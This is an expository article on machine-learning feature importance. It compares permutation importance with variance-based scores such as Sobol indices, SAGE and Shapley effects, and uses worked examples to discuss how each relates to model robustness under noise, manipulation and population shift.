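# Feature importance and model robustness: loss of accuracy versus change in output

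## What a feature importance score measures, and what robustness means

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case, called features, to guess something unknown about it. For example, a model might use the temperature, the day of the week and the number of rentals two days earlier to forecast how many bicycles a city will rent out on a given day. The forecast is the model's output, or prediction, and the number of bicycles actually rented is the true outcome. The rule usually comes from a learning algorithm, which searches for one with a small error on past cases whose outcomes are known (the training data). Error, or loss, is any number that grows as the predictions get worse, such as the average gap between forecast and actual rentals, or the share of loan applicants whom a model puts in the wrong class.

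A model with a small error on its training data may still do badly on new cases, because a flexible model can memorise quirks of the training data. This is called overfitting. To check for it, analysts hold out some cases as test data and measure the model's error on them after fitting. A model that does about as well on the test data as on the training data generalises, at least to new cases of the same kind.

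Many models that predict well are hard to interpret. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of many decision trees, and inspecting the trees one at a time reveals little. A feature importance score summarizes each feature's role in a single number. *Feature Importance*, a chapter of an online course from LMU Munich, describes methods as ranking features by their contribution either to a model's predictive performance or to the variance of its predictions. The difference matters for robustness, which is roughly a model's capacity to hold up when its inputs are noisy, when somebody tampers with them, or when the population changes. A feature can change the output a great deal without improving accuracy, so an auditor deciding which inputs to guard may get a different list from each kind of score.

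### Permutation importance: counting lost accuracy

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) extended it to any model under the name "model reliance". The procedure needs a fitted model, a table of held-out cases with one row per case and one column per feature, and the true outcome for every row.

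1. Run the model on the table and record its error, $e_{orig}$.
2. Pick one feature and shuffle its column, so that each row receives the value of some other row. Leave the other columns and the true outcomes where they are.
3. Run the same model on the altered table, without refitting it, and record the new error, $e_{perm}$.
4. Compare the two errors.
5. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the results, restore the column and go on to the next feature.

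After shuffling, each temperature still occurs in the column as often as before, but it no longer carries any information about the day in its row.

For step 4 the analyst can take a difference or a ratio:

$$FI_{diff} = e_{perm} - e_{orig}, \qquad FI_{ratio} = \frac{e_{perm}}{e_{orig}}.$$

With one model and one data set, the two forms rank the features the same way, because $e_{orig}$ is the same for all of them. Fisher and colleagues use the ratio. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the analyst scrambles the feature, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on it. Values below 1 are possible. For example, a model that treats a feature and the outcome as positively correlated when they are negatively correlated can have a lower loss on scrambled values than on real ones.

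The result of a single shuffle also depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues remove this randomness by pairing every row with every other row's value of the feature, which takes $n(n-1)$ predictions for $n$ rows. When that takes too much computation, they split the sample in half and swap the feature's values between the halves. Most software instead shuffles repeatedly and averages the results. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a Python library for machine learning, gives the example of a linear model of diabetes progression with 30 shuffles per feature. The model's $R^2$ on held-out data is 0.356, meaning that its predictions account for about 36% of the variance in the outcome. Shuffling a blood measurement labelled s5 lowers the score by 0.204, body mass index by 0.176, blood pressure by 0.088 and sex by 0.056, with standard deviations across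 shuffles between 0.023 and 0.050. The results also depend on the error measure. With mean absolute percentage error, sex no longer meets the threshold of two standard deviations and is not listed as important.

Other performance-based scores remove the feature differently. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives a general definition of the predictive power of a set of features as the drop in expected loss when the model can use that set, compared with a model that has no features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) takes the same perspective but grants that importance is "open to different interpretations". Leave-One-Covariate-Out, one of these scores, deletes the feature, refits the model and compares the losses. Fisher and colleagues object that this comparison involves two models and so does not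 measure how much either of them relies on the feature. The objection has some force for robustness, because a model already in use is not refitted when a sensor fails.

### Output-based importance: recording how far the prediction moves

The alternative also scrambles the feature, but measures how much the model's output changes instead of how much accuracy it loses. *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (2018) describes both as one general approach, in which the analyst perturbs a feature and measures how the model's output or loss varies.

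Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), explain the output version with a moving company that uses a classifier to help choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are strongly correlated inputs. An analyst sees that the classifier approves 20% of the women. He replaces every woman's entry for gender with a random value, and the number of approvals stays the same. He does the same with lifting ability, and women's hiring rises by 20%. He concludes that lifting ability influences these decisions more than gender does, without checking whether the people hired turned out to be good movers.

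Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, set the two ideas side by side. Let $X$ be a case drawn at random, $Y$ its true outcome and $h$ a classifier, and let $X'$ be the same case with one feature redrawn at random from the values it takes in the data. Then, in a slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{performance-based:}\quad P(h(X') \neq Y) - P(h(X) \neq Y)$$

$$\text{output-based:}\quad P(h(X') \neq h(X)).$$

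The second formula does not include the true outcome $Y$. For a yes-or-no classifier, every decision that scrambling flips goes either from right to wrong, in a share $a$ of cases, or from wrong to right, in a share $b$. Accuracy therefore falls by $a-b$, while the output changes in $a+b$ of the cases. If scrambling income flips 100 decisions out of 1,000, of which 90 were right before and 10 were wrong, accuracy falls by 8 percentage points and the output-based score is 10%. If scrambling postcode flips 200 of the 1,000 decisions, 100 in each direction, accuracy does not change but the output-based score is 20%. Income therefore ranks above postcode by loss of accuracy and below it by change in output.

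For models that return a number rather than a class, the usual output-based scores are based on variance, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. Sobol indices, for example, assign each feature a share of that variance.

An output-based score needs only the ability to run the model and a set of realistic inputs, while a performance-based score also needs the true outcomes. Datta and colleagues assume that an outside regulator can run the model and has realistic inputs, but lacks the true outcomes. A lender is in the same position in the first months of a new model, when nobody yet knows which borrowers will default. Shuffling a feature can make both scores depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. For example, if height and weight are both features, shuffling one of them can produce a person two metres tall who weighs 30 kilograms.

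### Molnar's argument

In his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025), Christoph Molnar writes that one limitation of permutation importance is its dependence on the model's error, which is sometimes not what the analyst needs. For example, an analyst may want to find out "how robust your model's output is when someone manipulates the features". Molnar says this analyst would not be interested in the loss of performance and should look instead at how much of the output's variance each feature explains.

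For example, if applicants can inflate the income on a loan form, the lender wants to know whether changing the income changes the decision, which is a separate question from whether the original decision was good. But the argument depends on an undefended assumption that explained variance also captures the effect of manipulation. Explained variance describes how the output changes as a feature ranges over its usual values, and a manipulator can go outside that range.

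There is also a case for using performance-based scores to study robustness. Fisher and colleagues say that importance measures tied to accuracy can help identify which variables need precise measurement and which scenarios may make a model fail, and both are questions about robustness. Molnar's own chapter, *Permutation Feature Importance*, describes a hypothetical analyst who can check only three features for measurement errors and picks the top three by permutation importance. The example is meant to show a problem with this method. If the temperature at 9:00 is added to a model that already has the temperature at 8:00, the two share their importance and may both drop out of the top three. So the choice between the scores is less settled than the passage on manipulation suggests.

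The chapter makes two further claims that experiments can check. The first is that explained variance and permutation importance "correlate strongly when the model generalizes well". A model with low test error and two clearly different rankings would count against this. The second is that the two scores diverge when a model overfits. If the model uses a feature unrelated to the outcome, the feature's permutation importance on held-out data will be around zero in expectation, while a variance-based score may be high because the prediction still changes with the feature. A model trained on pure noise is the extreme case. On the training data, permutation importance can also be high, because the feature helped the model fit those data and shuffling it raises the error.

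Molnar calls feature importance "just a ranking" that does not show whether raising a feature raises or lowers the prediction, or whether the effect depends on other features. The scores do show size as well as order. In his example of a model that predicts the sex of penguins, shuffling body mass multiplies the error by 15.4. But he is right about direction, and output-based scores that average absolute or squared changes also lose it. Anyone who worries about applicants overstating their income needs to know whether higher income helps an applicant, and neither kind of score shows this.

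### Four things that go by the name of robustness

The word covers several properties, and a feature that matters for one of them may be harmless for another.

Resistance to random noise is the mildest form of robustness. For example, a thermometer may read two degrees too high, a clerk may mistype an age, or a camera may produce grainy pictures in poor light. The recorded value changes but the true outcome doesn't, so a good model's output should barely change. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, classifies such cases under natural robustness and notes that they are more likely to occur in the real world than attacks.

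Deliberate manipulation also changes the record but not the outcome, and the attacker picks the change that does the most damage. The survey calls resistance to it adversarial robustness and defines it as maintaining performance under attack, whereas Molnar's example concerns only the output. How much the attacker's choice matters depends on the number of inputs. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a deep network with very many inputs can be orders of magnitude more robust to random noise than to the worst perturbation, because random noise goes mostly in harmless directions while an attacker searches for a harmful one. The same work reports that improving a network's resistance to the worst case also provably improves its resistance to random noise. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), however, cites evidence that adversarial robustness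 and robustness to common perturbations are independent attributes of a model. Both can be true, because a guarantee against random noise can be too loose to predict how models compare on common perturbations such as blur and bad lighting. Most of this evidence comes from deep networks, often with thousands of pixels as inputs. A loan model with twenty columns gives an attacker far fewer directions to try, so the gap between its robustness to random noise and to the worst case may well be smaller.

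Population shift is a different kind of event, since the cases themselves change. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, repeats a well-known example of an image model that has learned that grass predicts a cow, a shortcut that fails outside the kind of pictures it was trained on. To measure such failures, *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* gives the formula for "effective robustness",

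$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f)),$$

where $acc_1$ and $acc_2$ are the model's accuracies before and after the shift, and $\beta$ is the accuracy one would expect after the shift from an ordinary model that started at $acc_1$. If a model drops from 90% to 80% and ordinary models that start at 90% drop to 78%, its effective robustness is 2 points. Accuracy is the natural yardstick here because the true outcomes may have moved too. In a recession more borrowers default, and a credit model whose output stayed put would be failing. For noise and manipulation a large movement of the output is a warning sign, but under population shift it may be exactly what the model should do. Not everyone accepts accuracy as the yardstick even so: *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that the habit of judging robustness to shifted inputs by task performance lacks a theoretical justification.

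People also call an importance score robust when it is the same on a second run. This repeatability is a property of the explanation, not the model. Part of the variation between runs comes from randomly shuffling the feature values, and would occur even if the model never changed. The rest appears when the analyst refits the model on new data or with a new random seed, and it can be large even when the predictions hardly differ. Sen and colleagues show why with three credit models in a population where young people have low incomes and old people have high ones. One model uses only income, another only age, and the third both. The models make nearly identical predictions for ordinary applicants, but their importance scores differ greatly.

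The same paper proves a general version. Suppose that real cases fall in some region of the input space with probability at most $\epsilon$, and that scrambling a feature moves a share $\gamma$ of cases into that region from outside. Then for any classifier, there is another that disagrees with it on at most $\epsilon$ of real cases and whose output-based score for the feature is at least $\gamma/2$. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 40%, then for any classifier that ignores the feature, there is another that agrees with it on at least 99% of real cases but changes its decision at least 20% of the time when the feature is scrambled.

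Feature rankings can therefore vary from one fit to the next while predictions on ordinary cases stay stable. A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee robust predictions. If a forecasting model relies almost entirely on one temperature sensor, that sensor will rank first in every fit, but the forecasts will still be wrong when the sensor malfunctions.

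## Theory: when loss of accuracy and output variance agree

Molnar expects permutation importance and explained variance to correlate strongly when a model generalizes well. A mathematical reason is that the two scores are exactly proportional for a perfect model if the loss is squared error and the features are statistically independent. The proof also shows how this proportionality can fail for an imperfect model. The result holds for only one of the two senses in which a feature can "explain" variance.

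### Sobol indices

Both senses come from sensitivity analysis, in which engineers study which inputs of a computer simulation drive its output. Let $f(X)$ be the model's output for a randomly drawn case $X$, let $X_j$ be feature $j$, and let $X_{-j}$ be all the other features. The first-order Sobol index is

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f(X)\mid X_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

The inner expectation is the average prediction over all cases with the same value of $X_j$. In the bicycle example, this is the average forecast for all days at 10 degrees, all days at 11 degrees, and so on. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all forecasts.

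The total Sobol index reverses the roles:

$$S_j^{tot} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-j})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

The analyst fixes every feature except $j$, measures how much the output varies as $X_j$ changes, and averages the result over the values of the other features.

The two indices differ because of interactions. Ilya Sobol, after whom the indices are named, showed that a function with finite variance splits into a constant, one piece for each feature, one for each pair of features, and so on:

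$$f(X) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<k} f_{ik}(X_i, X_k) + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the mean output, $f_i$ is the effect of feature $i$ averaged over the others, and $f_{ik}$ is what features $i$ and $k$ together add beyond their separate effects. If the features are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. The first-order index includes only the variance of $f_j$, while the total index also includes the variance of every interaction involving feature $j$.

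For example, if $f = X_1 + X_1X_2$ and the two features are independent standard normals, the terms $X_1$ and $X_1X_2$ each have variance 1, and $X_2$ has no separate effect. The first-order indices are 50% for $X_1$ and 0% for $X_2$, while the total indices are 100% and 50%. The totals add up to more than 100% because the interaction counts towards both features. An analyst who looked only at the first-order index would dismiss $X_2$, although changing it changes nearly every prediction.

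Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, review several ways to estimate the total index. One of the simplest, the Jansen-Sobol estimator, works like this:

1. Draw a case at random and record the model's prediction.
2. Keep the case's other features and draw a new value of feature $j$ from the values it can take given the others. If the features are independent, the value from any other row will do.
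3. Run the model again, square the difference between the two predictions and halve it.
4. Repeat for many cases, average the results and divide by the variance of the predictions.

The halving is needed because the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance. With 1,000 cases and 20 features, the procedure takes 21,000 model runs. It is almost the same as permutation importance, except that it compares the new prediction with the old one and does not use the true outcome.

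### From movement of the output to loss of accuracy

Write $f$ for the original prediction, $f'$ for the prediction after shuffling feature $j$, and $Y$ for the true outcome. The new error $Y-f'$ equals the old error $Y-f$ plus the movement $f-f'$. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

$$E[(Y-f')^2] - E[(Y-f)^2] = E[(f-f')^2] + 2E[(Y-f)(f-f')].$$

The left side is permutation importance in its difference form. The first term on the right is the average squared change in the prediction, which is an output-based score. The second term is positive if shuffling tends to move predictions away from the outcome, and negative if it tends to move them towards it.

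With independent features, $f$ and $f'$ are two independent draws of the output for the same values of the other features. So the first term is

$$E[(f-f')^2] = 2E[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X_{-j})] = 2\,S_j^{tot}\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The second term vanishes if the model equals the true conditional mean, $f(X) = E[Y\mid X]$. This is the model that predicts, for every combination of feature values, the average outcome of all cases with that combination. Its errors average to zero at each combination. The shuffled value comes from an unrelated row, so knowing how far the prediction moved is no help in guessing whether the original error was positive or negative, and the product averages to zero. That leaves

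$$\text{permutation importance} = 2\,S_j^{tot}\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) credit Gregorutti with establishing this link in 2015. The factor $2\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the same for every feature, so the two scores rank the features in the same order.

Huang and Joseph prove that, for an outcome without noise, the total index equals the loss of $R^2$ when the best possible predictor can't use the feature. Such a predictor averages over the missing feature's values. A shuffled model instead uses a specific wrong value, and the random scatter of these wrong values adds the same amount of error again. The factor of two arises because shuffling a feature therefore increases a perfect model's squared error twice as much as switching to the best predictor without that feature.

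No real model is exactly the conditional mean, so we need a bound on the second term. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most $2\sqrt{e_{orig}\,E[(f-f')^2]}$, where $e_{orig}$ is the model's mean squared error before shuffling. If this error is 1 and shuffling a feature moves the predictions by a mean squared distance of 100, the feature's permutation importance must lie between 80 and 120. If shuffling moves them by only 4, the importance can be anything from 0 to 8. A low test error therefore guarantees that the two measures roughly agree for the features that move the output most, but it guarantees little about the order of the weak ones. A high test error doesn't prove that the measures disagree, because a model can equal the conditional mean and still have large errors when the outcome is noisy.

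### A model that uses an irrelevant feature

The second term matters most when a model has learned to use a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose that $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent standard normal features and that

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad f = 2X_1 + X_2 + 1.5X_3,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The model has the first two weights right but has also picked up a spurious weight on $X_3$. Its error is $\varepsilon - 1.5X_3$, so its mean squared error is $1 + 2.25 = 3.25$.

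Shuffling $X_1$ changes the prediction by $2(X_1 - X_1')$, which has a mean square of 8. This change is uncorrelated with the model's error, so the second term is zero and the permutation importance is 8. The same calculation for $X_2$ gives 2. Shuffling $X_3$ changes the prediction by $1.5(X_3 - X_3')$, which has a mean square of 4.5. But the model's error contains $-1.5X_3$, so the second term is $2 \times (-2.25) = -4.5$ and the permutation importance is 0.

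| Feature | Squared movement | Second term | Permutation importance | Error ratio | Contribution to output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3.46 | 4 (55%) |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.62 | 1 (14%) |
| $X_3$ | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 (31%) |

So $X_2$ and $X_3$ swap ranks. Because the model has no interactions, the first-order and total indices are equal, so the choice between them cannot explain the difference.

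The cancellation also occurs in nonlinear models. If a feature is independent of the outcome and of all the other features, shuffling its values between rows doesn't change the statistical properties of the data. The error therefore stays the same on average, however heavily the model uses the feature.

Changes to $X_3$ can still do harm. Someone who can raise one feature by one unit shifts the output by 1.5 through $X_3$ but by only 1 through $X_2$. If an unreliable sensor adds independent noise of variance 1 to a feature, the squared error rises by 4 for $X_1$, by 1 for $X_2$ and by 2.25 for $X_3$. Shuffling does not reveal this because the genuine values of $X_3$ already add 2.25 to the error and the shuffled values add the same amount in their place, whereas new noise adds to the existing error. In this example, the output-based ranking correctly orders the features by how much their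 measurement noise reduces accuracy, while permutation importance reverses $X_2$ and $X_3$.

A sensor that gets stuck at the feature's average value produces a third result. The error then rises by 4 for $X_1$ and by 1 for $X_2$, but falls by 2.25 for $X_3$, because the model loses an input that only added error. An analyst therefore has to specify what kind of fault is likely before choosing a score.

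### Model reliance and ratios below 1

Fisher and colleagues call the error ratios in the table "model reliance". The ratio for $X_3$ is exactly 1, which by their definition means no reliance, even though the model gives $X_3$ a larger weight than $X_2$. This is because their ratio measures how much the model relies on a feature for accuracy, and $X_3$ adds nothing to accuracy.

They also show that the reliance of an additive model can be written in terms of its coefficients. With independent standard normal features and a linear truth, the expression is very short. If a feature has weight $\beta$ in the truth and weight $c$ in the model, then

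$$\text{permutation importance} = 2\beta c, \qquad \text{contribution to output variance} = c^2.$$

If $c = \beta$, the permutation score is twice the variance score, as the general result requires. If the model gives the feature too much weight, the variance score grows faster than the permutation score. If it gives too little weight, as methods that shrink coefficients towards zero tend to do, the variance score falls faster.

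If $c$ has the wrong sign, permutation importance is negative and the ratio drops below 1. For example, with the same truth and the model $f = 2X_1 - 0.5X_2$, the squared error is $1 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$. Shuffling $X_2$ lowers it to $1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25$, a ratio of 0.69, so the model does better with a random value of $X_2$ than with the real one. Fisher and colleagues note that in many cases a model with a ratio below 1 implies the existence of a better one with a ratio of exactly 1. Here that model is $f = 2X_1$, with an error of 2. The variance contribution of $X_2$ is 0.25, which does not reveal the wrong sign because squaring the weight removes it.

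### An objection: the distinction is artificial

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) argues that the distinction between variance-based and loss-based scores is artificial. It gives several equivalent forms of the total Sobol index, without dividing by the variance. One is the average squared gap between the best prediction with the feature and the best prediction without it, a formula that does not contain $Y$. Another uses $Y$ to calculate the difference between the squared errors of these two predictions. The two forms are equal because the first also depends on the outcome implicitly, through best predictions that can't be found without knowing how outcomes depend on features.

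The mathematics is right, but it concerns the conditional mean, which is a property of the data. The same paper states that its goal is scientific discovery, and it uses the fitted model only as a stand-in for the process that generated the data. On this view, the weight on $X_3$ is an estimation error that should be handled when estimating the index, not in the index's definition. But a lender auditing a credit model is concerned with the fitted model itself, because applicants will face it with all its mistakes, and a dishonest applicant could exploit a spurious weight. For robustness, the distinction is therefore as large as the model's departure from the conditional mean.

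### SAGE and Shapley effects

The same contrast appears in two scores based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The rule adds features to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average gain from adding it. Shapley effects apply this rule to the model's output, and SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance) applies it to the model's performance (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*).

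Let $f_S$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in a set $S$ are known, so that $f_\varnothing$ is the overall mean prediction. With squared error, the payoffs of the set are

$$v_{SAGE}(S) = E[(Y-f_\varnothing)^2] - E[(Y-f_S)^2], \qquad v_{effect}(S) = \mathrm{Var}(f_S).$$

For $d$ features, either score then credits feature $j$ with

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

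The weights are the shares of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ join before $j$.

In the three-feature example, the order in which features join doesn't affect their scores. The Shapley effects are 4, 1 and 2.25, which add up to the output variance of 7.25. The SAGE values are 4, 1 and −2.25. They add up to 2.75, which is the difference between the error from always predicting the mean (6) and the model's error (3.25). The two scores are equal for the first two features and have the same size but opposite signs for the third. The negative SAGE value shows that the model would predict better without $X_3$, which the permutation importance of zero did not show.

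When features interact, the order in which they join matters. In $f = X_1 + X_1X_2$, the Shapley effects are 1.5 and 0.5, because the Shapley rule splits the interaction's variance equally between the two features. With independent features, each feature's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total contributions, and Shapley effects, unlike total contributions, never count an interaction twice.

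If we replace the outcome with the model's own output, so that $Y = f(X)$, the two payoffs become identical. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses this version under the name "conditional SAGE". Its payoff is minus the squared distance between $f(X)$ and $f_S$, which starts at $-\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$ with no features and rises to zero with all of them. This payoff does not depend on the true outcome. $X_3$ would score +2.25 by this definition, but it scores −2.25 by the original one. Anyone comparing published SAGE values needs to check which payoff the analyst used.

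Wallsberger and colleagues tested SAGE and Shapley effects on synthetic data with known relevant features. With XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, and 200 cases of the rarer class per feature, both scores identified the correct set of six features in most of 100 resampled data sets. With 100 such cases per feature, they almost never did. The two scores succeeded and failed together, which fits the theory because the XGBoost models separated the classes almost perfectly on test data. The results also show that both scores can be wrong about which features are relevant even when the model predicts well. The evidence is limited to four data sets from two generating processes.

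### Models that fit their data exactly

The second term is certain to be zero in one setting. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) examines multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a study under every defensible combination of choices, such as how to clean the data and which variables to control for. To find out which choices drive the result, many researchers fit a surrogate model that predicts the result from the choices and inspect its feature importances.

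The October 2026 paper proves that if the surrogate reproduces every result exactly, the expected permutation importance of a choice is twice its total Sobol index times the variance of the results. Because the surrogate makes no errors before shuffling, $Y - f$ is zero in every row and the second term disappears. The table also contains every combination of choices equally often, so the choices are independent and a shuffled row is always a combination that occurs in the table. Both conditions are rare outside such designed tables. Even a forest that reproduces its training data perfectly makes errors on new cases, so the equality is not guaranteed there.

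Rewolinski and colleagues also show what happens when the fit is imperfect, using a constructed table of eight results from three yes-or-no choices. Switching either of the first two choices changes the result by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Switching the third always changes it by 4 points. The total contributions to variance are 0.000625 for each of the first two and 0.0004 for the third, so an exact fit would give permutation importances of 0.00125, 0.00125 and 0.0008. A random forest with default settings gives about 0.00054, 0.00053 and 0.00073, ranking the third choice first. Each tree trains on a random sample of the eight rows and predicts an average for the rows it missed, which weakens the interaction between the first two choices.

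A variance-based score computed from a similar forest is wrong in the same way, with values of about 0.36, 0.35 and 0.63. The two kinds of score agree but misdescribe the table, because both describe the forest. This is an error for somebody studying the choices, but it would be useful to somebody who had to rely on the forest's predictions, since the forest does respond less to the first two inputs.

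The example also shows why the general result requires the total index. The first two choices affect the output only through their interaction, so their first-order indices are zero and the third choice ranks first. A first-order ranking can therefore contradict permutation importance even when the model is perfect.

### Other losses

The identity relies on squaring the error. With squared error, it also holds for classifiers that output probabilities, because the conditional mean of a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes.

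Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, need not agree with output variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that, for a perfect model, doing without a feature increases log loss by the conditional mutual information, which is the amount the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome when the other features are already known. Suppose one yes-or-no feature moves a borrower's risk of default between 1% and 5%, and another moves a different borrower's risk between 48% and 52%. If both values of each feature are equally common, the two features contribute the same output variance. But losing the first increases log loss about nine times as much, because log loss is more sensitive to a given change in probability when the probability is small.

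With plain accuracy, ranking features by loss of accuracy and by change in output can give different results even for the best possible classifier. If the probability of a yes is $p$ and shuffling a feature flips the decision, the chance of being right falls by $|2p-1|$. The fall is 0.8 at $p = 0.9$ but only 0.1 at $p = 0.55$. Suppose that, out of 1,000 decisions, shuffling income flips 100 at $p = 0.9$ and shuffling postcode flips 200 at $p = 0.55$. Accuracy then falls by 8 percentage points for income and by 2 for postcode, even though postcode changes twice as many decisions and may matter a great deal to an applicant near the borderline.

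Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about the noise, that for any strictly convex loss the perfect model's permutation importance is zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. The perfect model's output doesn't depend on such a feature either, so the two kinds of score agree on which features score zero, but they may disagree about the order of the rest. This guarantee doesn't cover plain accuracy, which is not a convex loss.

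### Dependent features

If features are correlated, the second term still vanishes for the conditional mean, because that argument did not require independence. However, the step from the squared movement to the total Sobol index no longer holds. The index varies a feature only over values that are plausible given the others, whereas shuffling can give it any value in the column.

The gap can be large. Suppose the true function and the model are both $2X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3$. All three features have variance 1, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_3$ is independent of both.

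| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Average squared movement after shuffling | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| First-order Sobol index | 89% | 89% | 6% |
| Total Sobol index | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

Once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ varies little, so its total index is small and $X_3$ ranks first. The first-order index of $X_1$ also includes the effect of $X_2$ and is larger than the total index. Huang and Joseph note that this is impossible with independent features and makes the indices hard to interpret. Yet the first two rows of the table are identical. For a perfect model, loss of accuracy and change in output agree whenever the analyst perturbs the feature in the same way for both. The disagreement in the table comes entirely from how the analyst replaces the feature's value.

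Bénard and colleagues find a related problem in random forests. As the sample grows, permutation importance converges to a sum of three terms. Two are related to Sobol indices, and the third grows with the dependence among the features. They conclude that permutation importance estimates the wrong quantity when features are dependent, and propose a replacement that estimates how much accuracy a forest would lose if retrained without the feature. They also find that popular software packages compute permutation importance in three different ways, which converge to different values. The versions differ in whether they compute it for each tree or for the whole forest, and in whether they use separate test data or the rows left out of each tree's sample.

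Reyero Lobo and colleagues restore the link to the total index by drawing a feature's new value from its distribution given the other features. With squared error and a perfect model, half the resulting rise in error is exactly $E[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-j})]$, the numerator of the total index. This method is better for finding features that carry information no other feature has, but it can mislead when applied to a broken sensor. If one of two neighbouring thermometers fails, the model will have to process pairs of temperatures that never occur in nature. Ordinary shuffling imitates this fault more closely, although a fitted model's output may be erratic for combinations absent from its training data.

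Correlation also affects the Shapley-based scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulate two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. SAGE gives the second feature a clearly positive value because it helps to predict the first when the first is missing. For a perfect model, the SAGE formula and Shapley effects both assign it 18% of the total. But the perfect model ignores the second feature, so noise or tampering in that column cannot change its predictions. A version of SAGE that needs less computation draws missing features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones, and gives the second feature zero. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* introduced this version as an approximation and noted that it reflects the model's mechanism more than the information in each feature. This makes it better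 suited to studying faults in a single column.

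## Theory: why output variance is not the same as robustness

Molnar advises an analyst who worries about manipulation to look at how much of the output's variance each feature explains. This advice is exactly right if the model is linear, the features are independent, and a manipulator can move any feature by up to two of its standard deviations. Changing a feature with weight $c$ and standard deviation $s$ can then move the output by at most $2|c|s$. The feature contributes $c^2s^2$ to the variance, so both measures rank the features in the same order. But manipulators can rarely move every feature by the same number of standard deviations, and many threats to a model don't involve manipulation.

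### Three changes to one model

The earlier model $f = 2X_1 + X_2 + 1.5X_3$ predicts the outcome $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ and puts a spurious weight on $X_3$.

If a faulty instrument adds a constant $d$ to every recorded value of a feature with weight $c$ in the model, the mean squared error rises by $c^2d^2$, because the model's original errors average zero. As with random sensor noise, ranking features by this increase gives the same order as ranking them by output variance.

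Now suppose that the instrument works but the feature really rises by $d$ in every case. If the feature's true weight is $\beta$, the outcome moves by $\beta d$ while the prediction moves by $cd$, so the squared error rises by $(c-\beta)^2d^2$. The increase is zero for $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the model has their weights right, and $2.25d^2$ for $X_3$.

Finally, suppose people try to raise their own scores. They can't change $X_1$, perhaps because an employer reports it, but they can add up to 3 to $X_2$ and up to 1 to $X_3$.

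| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to output variance | 4 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Rise in squared error if the record is wrong by $d$ | $4d^2$ | $d^2$ | $2.25d^2$ |
| Rise in squared error if the true value shifts by $d$ | 0 | 0 | $2.25d^2$ |
| Most that a person can add to the feature | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest gain in output | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Under a real shift, $X_3$ does all the harm, even though its permutation importance is zero. Shuffling can't reveal this because it doesn't change the distribution of $X_3$. Output variance doesn't reveal it either, since it ranks $X_1$ first, and $X_1$ is harmless here. Neither score gives the order of the gains in the last row, which depends on what people can change.

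The two scores together do contain the answer for a real shift, at least in this simple setting. Write $V$ for the contribution to variance, $c^2$, and $PI$ for the permutation importance, $2\beta c$. Then

$$(c-\beta)^2 = \left(\sqrt{V} - \frac{PI}{2\sqrt{V}}\right)^2,$$

which gives 0, 0 and 2.25 for the three features. A feature with a large $V$ and a small $PI$ is therefore worth investigating before the population changes. The formula requires a linear model, a linear truth and independent features with variance 1, and it assumes that the true relation survives the shift.

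### Rare failures

Variance is an average, so a large but rare effect may add little to it. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal features, and let the output be $X_1 + 10$ when $X_2$ exceeds 3 and $X_1$ otherwise.

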